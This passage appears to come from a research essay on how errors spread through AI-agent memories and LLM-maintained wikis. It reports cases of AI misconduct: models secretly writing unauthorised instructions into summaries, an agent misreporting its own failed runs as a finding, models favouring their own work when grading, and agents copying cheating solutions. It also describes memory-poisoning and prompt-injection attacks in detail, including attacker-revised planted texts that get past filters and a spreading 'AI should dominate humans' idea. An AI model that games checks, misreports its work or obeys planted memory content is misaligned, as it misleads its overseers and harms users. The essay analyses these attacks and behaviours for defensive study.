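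If there is a 1% chance that the five sources are copies, the odds that their shared answer is right fall from 59,049 to 1 to 588 to 1. A 10% chance cuts them to 62 to 1. Five independent sources almost never make the same mistake, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance of copying. At a 1% chance of copying, going from five sources to ten lowers the odds from 588 to 1 to 354 to 1. Ten independent sources would all be right only 35% of the time, compared with 59% for five, so complete agreement among ten points more strongly to copying.

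Agents can also share an error without copying it, through re-derivation. Ten agents that run on the same model may all misread the same document in the same way. Using different models would reduce that risk, but it wouldn't help if they all read the same wrong page.

False agreement also discourages checking, which had a large effect in the copying model. A reader has less reason to question an entry when four others seem to support it.

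Agents may check less when they work with others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring or deflecting problems. Mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming a safety lead did. Those agents were working on tasks together, not reading a shared store over months. Still, a wiki that everyone can correct seems to encourage the same assumption that someone else has already checked it.

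### Karpathy's wiki

The design behind Jones's conference wiki comes from a short text that Andrej Karpathy put online in April 2026 for people to paste into their own agents. Karpathy (2026), in *LLM Wiki*, keeps the original sources unchanged, has the model write all the pages, and uses a rules file to tell it what to do in each of three operations:

- **Ingest:** The user adds a source. The model reads it, writes a summary page and updates every other page the source bears on, often 10 to 15 of them.
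- **Query:** The user asks a question, and the model answers from the wiki's pages, with citations. The user can have good answers saved as new pages.
- **Lint:** The model periodically checks the wiki for contradictions between pages, outdated claims, missing links and pages that nothing links to. Programmers use this word for automatic checks on code.

Karpathy argues that ordinary retrieval doesn't save its work. If a question requires combining five documents, the model has to find and combine them again each time someone asks, whereas a wiki stores the result. He also argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit, but a model does not get bored and can update 15 files in one pass. He recommends staying involved, and prefers to add sources one at a time and read the summaries as he goes.

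Ingest and query differ in a way that matters for the comparison with protein databases. A page the model writes from an original source is one step from the evidence. An answer it writes from several pages and then saves is at least two steps away, and later answers can build on it. Karpathy presents this as a benefit, since a user's explorations accumulate along with the sources. How far premise 1 holds for such a wiki depends on how many of its pages began as answers.

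None of the lint checks he lists compares a page with the source behind it. Extended Brain's *The Wiki That Thinks* gives a hypothetical example of an error they could miss. One page of a wiki wrongly recommends scrambling stored passwords with SHA-256, a method so fast that a thief can use it to try billions of guesses per second. The model links the page on login practices to this one, then reads the login page when it writes about account security. Eventually four pages recommend SHA-256 and cite one another. Lint finds no contradiction because the pages agree. By the earlier arithmetic, a reader who took them for independent sources would put the odds that the advice is right at 6,561 to 1, when they should be 9 to 1.

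The example is not ideal, because a current model has probably learned in training that SHA-256 is a poor choice for passwords and might flag it. It would not have learned about a company's suppliers or a user's medical history.

### Objections and early users

A comment beneath Karpathy's *LLM Wiki* (2026) raised the concern that rewriting might, over many updates, remove nuance or turn a model's inventions into "ground truth". Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which GPT-5.4's rules got worse as it kept updating them, give this some support. The day after Karpathy published the design, a commenter on Hacker News asked why it would not lead to model collapse, and predicted that the model would mostly rewrite valid information at greater length. Model collapse is a less fitting comparison, because the owner can regenerate the pages from the unchanged sources.

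Gohr, of the wiki software DokuWiki, raises a different objection in *Thoughts on "LLM Wikis"*. He points out that Karpathy designed the system for one person. It has no page owners, permissions or approval step, and when an agent rewrites whole sections, it is unclear who answers for the change. Gohr's company sells wiki services, so he has a commercial interest, but the gap he describes is real. Readers can't tell five independent accounts from five copies of one account unless they know where each entry came from.

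Users have been fairly positive, with reservations. The journalist Casey Newton has a wiki of more than 1,440 pages on the technology industry. In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, he calls it easily the most useful thing he tried that year for his desk work, but says it needs more or less constant maintenance. Before he writes or speaks about a story, he still opens the original sources to make sure the wiki page contains nothing invented. A writer at the trade publication R&D World built about 760 pages, of which about 430 had passed enough review to be published. Every factual sentence must have a citation, and scripts reject pages that break the rules. After a month, the time saved roughly equaled the time spent.

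These two owners keep going back to the evidence, so we can learn little from their experience about a wiki that agents maintain unsupervised. Another user, commenting under Karpathy's text, relies less on people and more on fresh data. This user keeps about 7,500 notes on a group of servers, and scheduled programs update the wiki from the live systems, so many new entries have direct evidence in the terms of the copying model. The user's biggest problem has been that the agent updates some pages but misses related ones, which then go out of date unnoticed.

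### Twenty answers out of twenty

*Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) documents an error in such a wiki and how it was found. Two researchers and their coding agents built a program that reads manufacturers' websites and tries to answer the same 20 questions for each manufacturer. The wiki recorded 20 answers out of 20 for one manufacturer and then for a second, which seemed to confirm that the questions worked well for different companies.

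Later, while testing a new version, one of the researchers noticed an answer that cited "Prior knowledge" of the company as its source. The model had answered from its training when it could not read the website. The researcher rechecked the earlier experiments and found that the program had been counting any response as an answer, including "not visible on this page". Only 14 of the first 20 answers and 12 of the second 20 were based on evidence. After a fix, the program reached 18 for each manufacturer.

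This is false agreement without copying, because the same faulty counter produced both results. The fault also hid some of the evidence against it. The program stopped exploring a site once it seemed to have run out of new answers, and the inflated count made it stop too soon. After the fix, it extracted 54 concepts from one site instead of 16.

The researcher could do the audit without repeating the experiments because the project had kept the full response to every question. A wiki with only the totals would have shown no sign of a problem. Even with the full responses, the audit happened only after a person noticed one oddly labelled answer. It searched for hedging phrases, so it could have missed answers that the model took from its training and stated confidently.

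Saboia Moreira and Sweet made the wiki append-only by convention, so the inflated figures remain beside the corrected ones. This preserves the history, but an agent that retrieves only the old page could repeat the wrong number unless that page points to the correction. They also designed a way for several kinds of agent to share one wiki, with log entries that name both the person and the agent, but it was not yet in full use when they wrote.

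### What it costs to save answers

If a wiki saved a great deal of computation, its owner might accept some errors in return. Wen and Ku (2026), in *Knowledge Compounding*, measured this with a wiki built from one long document about an agent framework called OpenClaw. They asked it four questions about the developer and counted tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes:

| How the system answered | Tokens for four questions |
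|---|---|
| From the wiki, saving new findings | 47,000 |
| From the whole document each time | 305,000 |
| By ordinary retrieval (estimated) | 13,600 |

The wiki cost far less than rereading everything but more than three times as much as ordinary retrieval. It was also slower, taking 81 seconds for one recorded answer compared with about 3.4 seconds for retrieval. Wen and Ku simulated 30 days of use, and retrieval stayed cheaper throughout, even when the questions kept returning to the same topics.

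They argue that the extra tokens are justified because the wiki gained a page and five facts that later questions can use. Two of the four answers did use only 3,000 to 4,000 tokens, because the wiki already contained what was needed. But a saved page helps only if it is accurate, and four questions are too few to show how accurate the wiki would remain.

Their rules may also make errors harder to find. An agent must consult the wiki first and may search the web only after the agent in charge of the wiki reports that it has no answer. A wrong page would prevent the search that could expose it. In the experiment, the system answered one question from the wiki. When the researchers restarted it and asked the same question, it searched the web and found six facts that the wiki lacked, including that the developer had joined OpenAI. If it had followed the rule that a repeated question should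 get its stored answer, the wiki would have stayed incomplete.

### Feeding answers back into a searched collection

Retrieval corpora are easier to study over many rounds, because researchers can add model-written text and ask the same questions again. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) did this in *Spiral of Silence* with five models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 200 factual questions from each of four datasets. The models first answered from memory, and the researchers added the answers to a collection of human-written text. For the rest of the ten rounds, the models answered using text retrieved from the growing collection, and the researchers added those answers too.

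At first, the added text improved the search results. With one search method, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82% on one question set. In later rounds this share fell by an average of 21% on one question set and 19% on another. Human-written text dropped to less than a tenth of the top 50 results, but the models' answers stayed about as accurate as before.

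Chen and colleagues explain this by looking at right and wrong answers separately. In early rounds, a model that answered wrongly often had a correct document among its search results, but by the tenth round it almost never did. When a model answered correctly, nearly all its results were correct too. Few questions still switched from right to wrong or back. The overall error rate therefore hardly moved, but each remaining error became much harder to correct because the search returned documents that agreed on the wrong answer.

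This resembles the copying model with separate families of entries. In that model, some families end up almost entirely right and others almost entirely wrong, and the average accuracy doesn't show the split.

### When the new text stays close to the evidence

Accuracy also held up in a more recent experiment, for a different reason. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. They then added AI-written articles one at a time, up to 20 per question. The small model GPT-5-nano wrote the articles from random combinations of the original pages and was told to write them for search engines. These are the results with a standard keyword search:

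| Articles added per question | AI share of collection | AI share of top ten results | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 69.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 69.1% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 67.7% |

When a language model ranked the results instead, the AI share ended at a similar level, and accuracy rose from 68.4% to 70.2%. The correct answer appeared in 67% of the articles, compared with 52% of the pages they displaced.

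Yu and colleagues call the outcome "deceptively healthy" because the answers remain good while the sources become less diverse. However, every AI article in this test was written directly from the original pages, not from an earlier AI article, just as UniRule's annotations come directly from tested proteins. The experiment therefore shows that model-written text can dominate search results without lowering accuracy, but it doesn't test what happens when errors can pass from one article to the next. It does create good conditions for false agreement, since up to 20 articles draw on the same ten pages.

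### Ten identical answers

Feedback can turn a range of opinions into a single one, even when a question has no clear right or wrong answer. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, used questions such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from a set of references. The researchers then had it expand one answer into an online article, which they made available as a reference in the next round. They called the answers collapsed when all ten named exactly the same people or products. For broader questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, the answers had to be paraphrases of one another.

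Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. In the most realistic version, the model's articles went into a pool with the original references, and a search tool chose what the model read. When GPT-5.2 answered 742 questions comparing people or products, the share of collapsed answers rose from 7% in the first round to 74% at the end. Without the model's articles, the answers did not collapse.

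In another version, each new article replaced one of the original references, and a single article had a surprisingly large effect. The first replacement raised the share of the 101 questions that had collapsed from 3% to 23%, while replacing all the references at once raised it to only 29%. The models cited their own articles more often than the number of articles would predict, even after Druck and Smith allowed for differences in quality. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed on most questions.

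Which answer survived depended partly on luck. One streamer appeared in half of the first ten answers and in all ten by the fifth round, while another, whom the model had often named, disappeared. When the researchers ran the same question nine times, different names survived each time.

This removes a useful sign of doubt. People can judge how firm a model's answer is by asking the same question several times and comparing the results. A name that appears in five answers out of ten is probably debatable. After a few rounds of feedback, it may appear in all ten without any new evidence about streamers, and an agent that asked ten times would be counting copies of one early answer.

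Druck and Smith measured sameness, not accuracy, and deliberately left out questions with one correct answer. They also added no new human writing during the simulations. Adding some would probably have slowed the collapse, but how much it would help in practice depends partly on whether people or AI write the new material. Using an AI detector, they classified 43% of the references that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-generated, up from 39% in January.

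### What is missing for large shared stores

None of these experiments follows errors through a large store that many agents both write and maintain. Chen and colleagues came closest, with five models adding to one collection, but unlike agents with a shared wiki, those models could not edit or remove earlier text. Druck and Smith cite a simulation by Wang and colleagues (2025; not the team behind Anti-Persistence) in which several models sharing a retrieval database grew more alike, but that result also concerns similarity rather than errors. Wen and Ku leave wikis with several users to future work, and the personal wikis have an owner who reads them.

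To find out whether a shared store gets worse as it grows, researchers would have to check a random sample of its entries against outside evidence at regular intervals. They would also have to record which entries an agent had read before it wrote each new one. Without that record, they could count how many entries agree on a claim, but not how many separate sources those entries came from.

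## Planted content compared with honest mistakes

The errors described so far were honest mistakes, or errors that researchers inserted to simulate them. Planted content, by contrast, is text that someone puts into a store to mislead its later readers, which security researchers call poisoning. The attacker often needs no access to the store, because an agent that reads a web page, an email or a shared document may save part of it to memory. The writer can also be a model. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that models in training had written unauthorised instructions into summaries for their own later use.

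Protein databases offer little precedent for planted content, since their errors, such as the misspelling "putaitve", are mostly accidental. Someone who plants an entry can write it to be retrieved and believed, include instructions as well as claims, and rewrite it if a check catches it. Planted entries could therefore be more likely to be copied than correct ones, which in the copying model greatly raises the final share of wrong entries.

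### Text written to be retrieved and believed

An honest mistake turns up in a search only if its wording happens to match the query. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions that planted text must meet to change a system's answer to a chosen question. The search must return the text for that question, and the text must lead the language model to the intended false answer.

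The experiment used 100 questions from each of three collections, which held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts. For each question, the researchers added five false texts to the collection, and the system read the five best matches before answering. With Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the researchers' chosen false answer to 91–99% of the questions, depending on the collection.

Some of the comparison tests used plain false statements, with nothing added to help them match the question. These are the closest thing in the study to honest mistakes. They produced the false answer for 69% of the questions in one collection, 57% in another and all of them in the third. Adapting such statements to the search raised the first two figures to 97% and 91%. Text that matched the question but did not support a false answer almost always came up in the search, but it produced the false answer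 for at most 6% of the questions.

Tailoring planted texts to the search engine therefore helped, but a plain falsehood on the right subject was already effective. The number of planted texts probably mattered more. The search returned five results and the attacker had planted five texts, so the model usually read nothing else. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only if planted texts outnumber correct ones in the results. An honest mistake has to be copied several times before it can form such a majority, but an attacker can create one immediately by writing five versions of the same falsehood.

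### Instructions as well as claims

A language model receives everything in its context window as text, and it may follow an instruction in a stored note as if the user had written it. A wrong annotation can mislead a biologist about a protein, but the biologist would not mistake it for an instruction.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* with two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In each of 3,240 tests, an agent came across planted text during an ordinary task, and the researchers checked whether the planted content had entered its memory. If it had, they started a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent behaved as the attacker wanted.

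Some of the planted texts contained an open command to remember something. Others contained only a plausible false fact that looked worth saving:

| Planted text | OpenClaw: entered memory | OpenClaw: changed behaviour once stored | Hermes: entered memory | Hermes: changed behaviour once stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open command | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
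| Average of all kinds tested | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

Once in memory, the open commands had much more influence than the false facts, but not every kind of command did. Another kind entered OpenClaw's memory in 68% of tests but changed later behaviour in only 14% of those cases.

Planted claims also often entered memory when they appeared several times in what the agent read, in 45% of tests on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes. The agents tended to treat repeated claims as important when they condensed their context.

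The design of the memory made a large difference. Hermes saves information readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's memory is used only when the agent decides to search it. About 43% of attempts on Hermes both entered memory and changed later behaviour, compared with about 5% on OpenClaw. These figures were calculated by multiplying the rates for the two steps for each kind of text, then averaging the results. The rates come from a single model. In the tests that involved email, chat or web pages, the researchers also gave the agent the planted text in a labelled block, so it did not have to find the text itself.

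### An author who can adapt

An attacker whose text fails can try another version. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. Their agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and worked through sequences of 3 to 35 tasks in office software, travel booking, banking or the chat program Slack. Each agent used one of five memory systems. The researchers planted text in something the agent read during its first task and did not intervene again.

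They began with ordinary planted texts. Then they had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, revise the texts over several rounds with information about the memory system and the results of practice runs. These are the shares of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted:

| Memory system | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% |
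| Mem0 | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% |

Revising the planted text had little effect on how often Letta supplied it to the agent. When Letta did supply it, the agent complied in 24% of tasks with the original text and 64% with the revised text.

An attacker can adapt to filters in the same way. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors. The best one caught 84% of the planted texts that had telltale signs of an attack, such as commands, but only 43% of those without them. An attacker who learns that a filter looks for commands can write a plausible false fact instead.

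### Entering, being retrieved and changing behaviour

For an attack to work, the planted text has to enter the store, a search has to return it, and the agent has to act on it. The attack's "success rate" may refer to any of these three steps. Early studies assumed the first step would succeed. Zou and colleagues themselves added the false texts to the collections. To show that an attacker might do the same, they cited a conservative estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents are open to malicious editing.

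In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) also started with planted records already in place, putting between 2 and 20 into the stores of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent. The records were designed to be retrieved only when a user's request contained a particular phrase. This makes the attack hard to notice, but it works only if the phrase gets into the request.

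When the phrase was present, the agent retrieved only planted records in 81.2% of tests. In those tests, it chose the intended action 59.4% of the time. The intended final effect, such as a collision, followed in 62.6% of all tests.

That last figure probably includes ordinary failures. In one setting, the health-records agent chose the attacker's intended action in only 8% of the cases where retrieval succeeded, yet the researchers recorded the final effect in 69% of all tests. The same agent failed 67% of its tasks when nobody attacked it.

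A year later, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an attacker may need no special access. They acted as an ordinary user who could only send requests and read the replies. Their requests led the agent to produce faulty reasoning about a chosen subject, such as a particular patient, and the agent saved that reasoning as a record of its work. If another user later asked about the same patient, the agent might retrieve the record and look up the wrong person.

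The attack worked on agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o that handled health records, online shopping and general questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced a harmful record, and 76.8% of later requests about the chosen subject then went wrong, ranging from 57% to 99% across the settings. The attack depends on all users sharing one memory, since a record in the attacker's private memory would never reach anyone else.

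The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Entered the store | Retrieved | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Assumed | 89–100% of the texts the model read | 91–99% of chosen questions |
| Chen, Xiang and colleagues | Assumed | 81% of requests with the phrase | 63% of requests with the phrase |
| Dong and colleagues | 98% | Not reported separately | 77% of requests on the chosen subject |
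| Dash and colleagues | 34% and 67% | Not reported separately | 17% and 65% of cases where the text was stored |
| Yang and colleagues, before revision | 61–99% | 33–90% of later tasks | 8–21% of later tasks |

Yang and colleagues counted every later task, while the first three studies tested only requests that the attack was aimed at, so the lower figures in the last row do not show that newer agents are safer. In their tests, Graphiti stored the planted text in 98% of runs but supplied it in only a third of later tasks, because it keeps full records of each session but answers searches with short extracted facts. In one banking run, the full record contained the planted text word for word, but the facts Graphiti returned did not include it.

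### Copies in the same memory

Most of these experiments end when the agent first misbehaves. Comparing planted content with errors in protein databases also requires knowing whether the planted content gets into new entries.

Yang and colleagues tested this by recording which entries contained the planted content after the first task. They counted the content as having spread if a later search returned it in an entry that the memory system had created or changed since then. This happened in all five systems. Among later tasks for which the system retrieved planted content, between 18% and 40% involved at least one of these new or changed entries, rising to between 37% and 63% with the revised texts. These entries usually came up together with the original, so an agent could see the same instruction twice and treat it as an established rule.

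The experiment also provides some evidence of error reproduction. When a task ended, the researchers passed a record of it to the memory system but left out the entries that the agent had retrieved, so the system could not simply save those entries again. The new copies must have come either from the agent's own words and actions, which is error reproduction, or from the memory system's rewriting of its older notes. The published figures don't separate these two routes. Still, the result is stronger evidence that the full cycle occurs, at least for planted content, than that of Wang and colleagues, who found only an association between faulty rules and their descendants.

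In longer sequences of up to 60 tasks from all four areas, planted content lost influence over time in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, it kept influencing about 15% of tasks, probably because Letta keeps part of its memory permanently in the agent's context. These results don't show planted content taking over a memory, and the decline in the other four systems fits what the copying model predicts for any single error.

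### From one agent to the next

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that followed false facts from one agent to several others and then into a store. The researchers set up group chats of five agents running on small open models. They altered the model behind one agent so that it gave a false answer to a particular question and supported it with invented evidence. After the chat, the other four agents gave the false answer in 22% to 51% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

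The researchers then stored chats in which the false claim had already spread. Each test used a retrieval corpus of 1,000 chats, only one of which concerned the claim. Agents that later consulted the corpus gave the false answer 19% to 51% of the time. The chats contained no instruction to pass the claim on, so from the second agent onward it spread much as an honest mistake would.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied messages that do include a request to pass them on. They placed six agents on a shared programming project and gave one of them an idea to promote. They counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

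A harmless idea, protecting whales, spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Both kinds of idea spread much less when the first agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent.

In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in the files they kept. If an agent passes the idea on in a share *p* of its meetings, the number of converted agents grows when

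$$n\,p > 1$$

where *n* is the number of new agents that each converted agent meets. At a rate of 25%, for example, each would have to meet more than four others. The same threshold applies to errors in a shared store.

Some ideas survived ten meetings largely intact. Others kept spreading but lost their original content. For instance, a message about American dominance turned into one about the Linux computers that the agents ran on. An instruction to copy a message exactly could preserve its content. An honest mistake comes with no such instruction to keep it from being garbled, and adding one to a protein annotation would have no effect.

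Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but limited at present. They had to refine the messages over many generations with a language model's help, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread. Agents without a task of their own were also easier to convert than agents that had one.

### Conditions closer to real use

*MemPoison* (2026) observes that earlier research on poisoned memories relies on simplifying assumptions, one of which is a nearly empty memory. The agents that Dong and colleagues attacked started with four records or none. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of health records fell from 69% to 31%, but it stayed above 80% in two other settings. Attackers can also interfere with each other. An earlier attack on the same memory cut a later one's success rate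 from 50% to 30% in one case and from 87% to 70% in another.

Yang and colleagues filled the memories with about 50 earlier conversations before the tasks began. Four of the five systems still stored the planted text more than 95% of the time, but searches could now return many other entries instead. The planted text changed the agent's behaviour in at most about 5% of later tasks with any system, and in none with Letta. But the chance of it affecting at least one task grows as the agent performs more of them. With Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 45% of runs.

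Zou and colleagues needed only five planted texts among millions, so a store's size alone does not make it safe. Those texts concerned a single question, so they competed only with other texts about that question. A planted instruction meant to influence all of an agent's future work has to compete with everything in the agent's memory. The easiest targets are therefore probably subjects with few honest entries in the store, such as a small supplier or a rarely used program.

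Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from a session, stored the planted text in 61% of runs with an empty memory and 48% of runs with a full one. Rewriting a session as extracted facts can therefore drop an attacker's instructions as well as true details.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence from real use. An August 2026 analysis by the security company Forcepoint, for example, uses a constructed scenario, not an observed attack. The best count of real attempts comes from Microsoft (2026). Its security researchers spent 60 days examining links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory.

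The links often sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, and some prompts also included a paragraph of advertising. The senders were all real businesses, in fields that included health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons were already available.

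Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The count covers only links in email traffic, so it is a poor measure of how common the practice is on the web as a whole.

These companies wanted to influence what an assistant recommends, a more modest aim than making it look up the wrong patient. Their influence may also be harder to notice, because a stored note that a firm is trustworthy doesn't make a program fail or contradict another record. The user sees only the recommendation and would have to open the list of saved memories to learn where it came from.

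## Whether errors are found, and whether corrections reach the copies

In protein databases, errors tend to last. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a sample of misannotated records, 96% were unchanged, and corrections in one database often fail to reach the next. Unlike annotation software, agents can test many of their entries and rewrite them. How far premises 3 and 4 hold for agent stores depends on how well agents use these abilities.

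### Why agents might catch their own errors

Software that annotates proteins gets no feedback from how they function, but an agent often learns within seconds whether its notes were right. If they give the wrong command for starting a server, the server doesn't start, and the agent can look up the right command and correct the notes.

An agent can also return to the evidence. In a wiki like Karpathy's, the original documents are in a neighboring folder, and rereading one takes far less effort than testing an enzyme. In the copying model, the share of entries that were wrong fell sharply even when readers caught only half the errors they were about to copy.

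Newer models can recheck what older ones wrote. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines AI agents and the new validation bottleneck in science* argues that better reasoning helps agents catch their own errors as they work. But models were recently poor at finding other people's errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a test in which six models, including OpenAI's o3, looked for real errors in scientific manuscripts, and their stated confidence was only weakly related to their success. *To Err Is Human* (2025) nevertheless used language models to look for errors in published AI papers, partly because later research may build on unnoticed mistakes.

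Checks work better when a model can compare a claim with something outside its own judgement. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a program that extracts each checkable claim from a model's reasoning about chemistry and tests it against databases and physical laws. It looks up the correct value only when a claim fails. They conclude that finding errors is harder than repairing them. Errors are most common for rare substances, where the model's confidence is least reliable. Such a check depends on the databases being right.

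Repeated checks could remove nearly all the errors in a store, but only if they don't all miss the same ones. If each check finds 30% of the remaining errors, ten checks would leave about 3% of the original errors. Suppose instead that half of the errors can't be detected by any model, and each check finds 60% of the others that remain. The first check still finds 30% of all errors, but ten checks leave half of them in place.

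Checks can also damage correct entries, as Jiang and colleagues found when a small model repaired its own memory. In their test, the model corrected 20% of its wrong answers and made 3.5% of its right ones wrong. If it kept repairing at those rates, the share of wrong answers would fall from 27% and level off at about 15%, but a store that started with less than 15% wrong would get worse.

### Misreading the result

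An agent can notice a failure and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If an agent saved that finding, later readers would probably take it for direct evidence, since it came from a real experiment.

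Newer models still fall short on such tasks. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Models also tend to favour their own work when they grade it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

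A wiki's owner therefore has reason to be wary of having the same model write and check the pages. A model from another company would avoid this bias, though it might misread the same document in the same way. Grading work is also a different task from finding false sentences in it, so the study does not show how many errors a model would miss in its own wiki.

Sometimes the feedback is wrong. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid on agents built on six frontier models. In these experiments, 94% of coding agents copied an accepted solution that cheated after seeing one. The behaviour persisted on new problems and even after rejection. In a store that keeps whatever passed its tests, such a solution could appear proven to every later agent.

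### Errors that nothing tests

Many wrong entries never cause a visible failure. An agent that follows the rule "Open every cabinet and drawer before using an appliance" still heats the egg, but more slowly. The AI Village agents could keep sending emails whether or not Heifer had validated their tool.

A small calculation shows what this does to the spread of errors. Suppose that each use of a wrong entry exposes the error with probability *t*, after which someone removes the entry, and produces a copy with probability *c*. The average number of copies an entry produces before its removal is then

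$$\frac{c}{t}$$

If *c* is 5% and *t* is 50%, as might be the case for a command, the entry produces 0.1 copies on average and the error soon dies out. If *t* is 1%, the entry produces five copies on average, and each can produce five more. An error therefore tends to spread when a use is more likely to copy it than to expose it. The same store can hold both kinds of entry, so premise 3 may be false for an agent's commands and true for its notes about customers.

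People can check some untested entries in other ways. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) draws on building a database of electro-optic coefficients, which describe how an electric field changes the way light passes through a material. The values came from published papers. To find wrong ones, the paper recommends checking values against physical laws, comparing independent papers, and having models and people audit the data.

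It also warns that an AI looking for the most promising materials in unchecked data will often pick the largest errors. The search favors these entries because their errors make their values extreme. The copying model gives its worst results when, as here, wrong entries are more likely to be used than right ones. Making the material would reveal the mistake, but only after someone had paid for the experiment.

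### Twenty years of the wrong reaction

Even an experiment on the right protein can fail to correct an error. In *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase*, Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni (2013) traced one that passed from a database into scientific papers and back.

Many organisms produce ureidoglycolate when they break down purines, a group of compounds that includes two of the building blocks of DNA. One kind of enzyme releases ureidoglycolate's nitrogen as ammonia, and another releases it as urea. The two reactions have different EC numbers, but both also produce glyoxylate.

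The yeast gene *DAL3* codes for an enzyme that releases urea. Biologists named the enzyme "ureidoglycolate hydrolase" before anyone had discovered the reaction that releases ammonia instead. In 1992 the Enzyme Commission, which gives enzymes their official names, chose the same name for a plant enzyme that releases ammonia.

In October 1993, the yeast protein's Swiss-Prot record listed the EC number for the ammonia reaction. The paper cited in the record gave neither the reaction nor an EC number, so the curator had apparently inferred the number from the name. Software then copied the assignment to thousands of related genes.

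Researchers working on *E. coli* missed a chance to catch the mistake. They found a related gene, *allA*, and showed that deleting it stopped the bacterium from processing ureidoglycolate. But their test measured glyoxylate, which both the correct reaction and the ammonia reaction listed in the databases produce, so it could not distinguish between them. Another team later determined the protein's three-dimensional structure and described its reaction as the databases did. Databases then used the structure as evidence for the ammonia reaction.

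Several papers had the right reaction, and an earlier experiment had shown that the *E. coli* enzyme releases urea. Percudani and colleagues confirmed this with a test that distinguished the two reactions. The enzyme produced no ammonia until they added urease, which breaks down urea into ammonia. Yet after about 20 years and 90 database releases, six of the seven databases they examined still had the wrong reaction for the yeast protein, the *E. coli* protein or both.

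The error also affected a study of a fungus that causes a life-threatening lung infection. The researchers interpreted their results on the assumption that the fungus's version of the enzyme releases ammonia. Percudani and colleagues say those results need reinterpreting.

They suggest that the error lasted partly because nobody had submitted a sequence record with the correct, experimentally supported assignment. Publishing a paper does not by itself correct a database, so they submitted an annotation to GenBank, reported the error through UniProt's feedback form and planned to email the curators of the other databases. People had to report the correction to each database separately, although software had spread the wrong assignment automatically.

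The *E. coli* experiment also shows that using an entry tests it only if the result depends on whether the entry is right. An agent's success at a task is evidence for a note it used only if the agent would probably have failed had the note been wrong.

The scientific literature has a similar problem with corrections. The University of Cambridge's *Will AI speed literature reviews or derail them entirely* notes that reviewers unknowingly cite retracted papers in systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies, and that most of the affected reviews remain uncorrected.

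### Sentences that outlive their source

Bell and colleagues compared the sentences in successive releases of UniProt to find out how often copies survive a correction. They treated the first entry to contain a sentence as its origin and later entries with the same sentence as copies. The 8,355 sentences mentioned earlier are the ones they found that had disappeared from the original entry but remained elsewhere.

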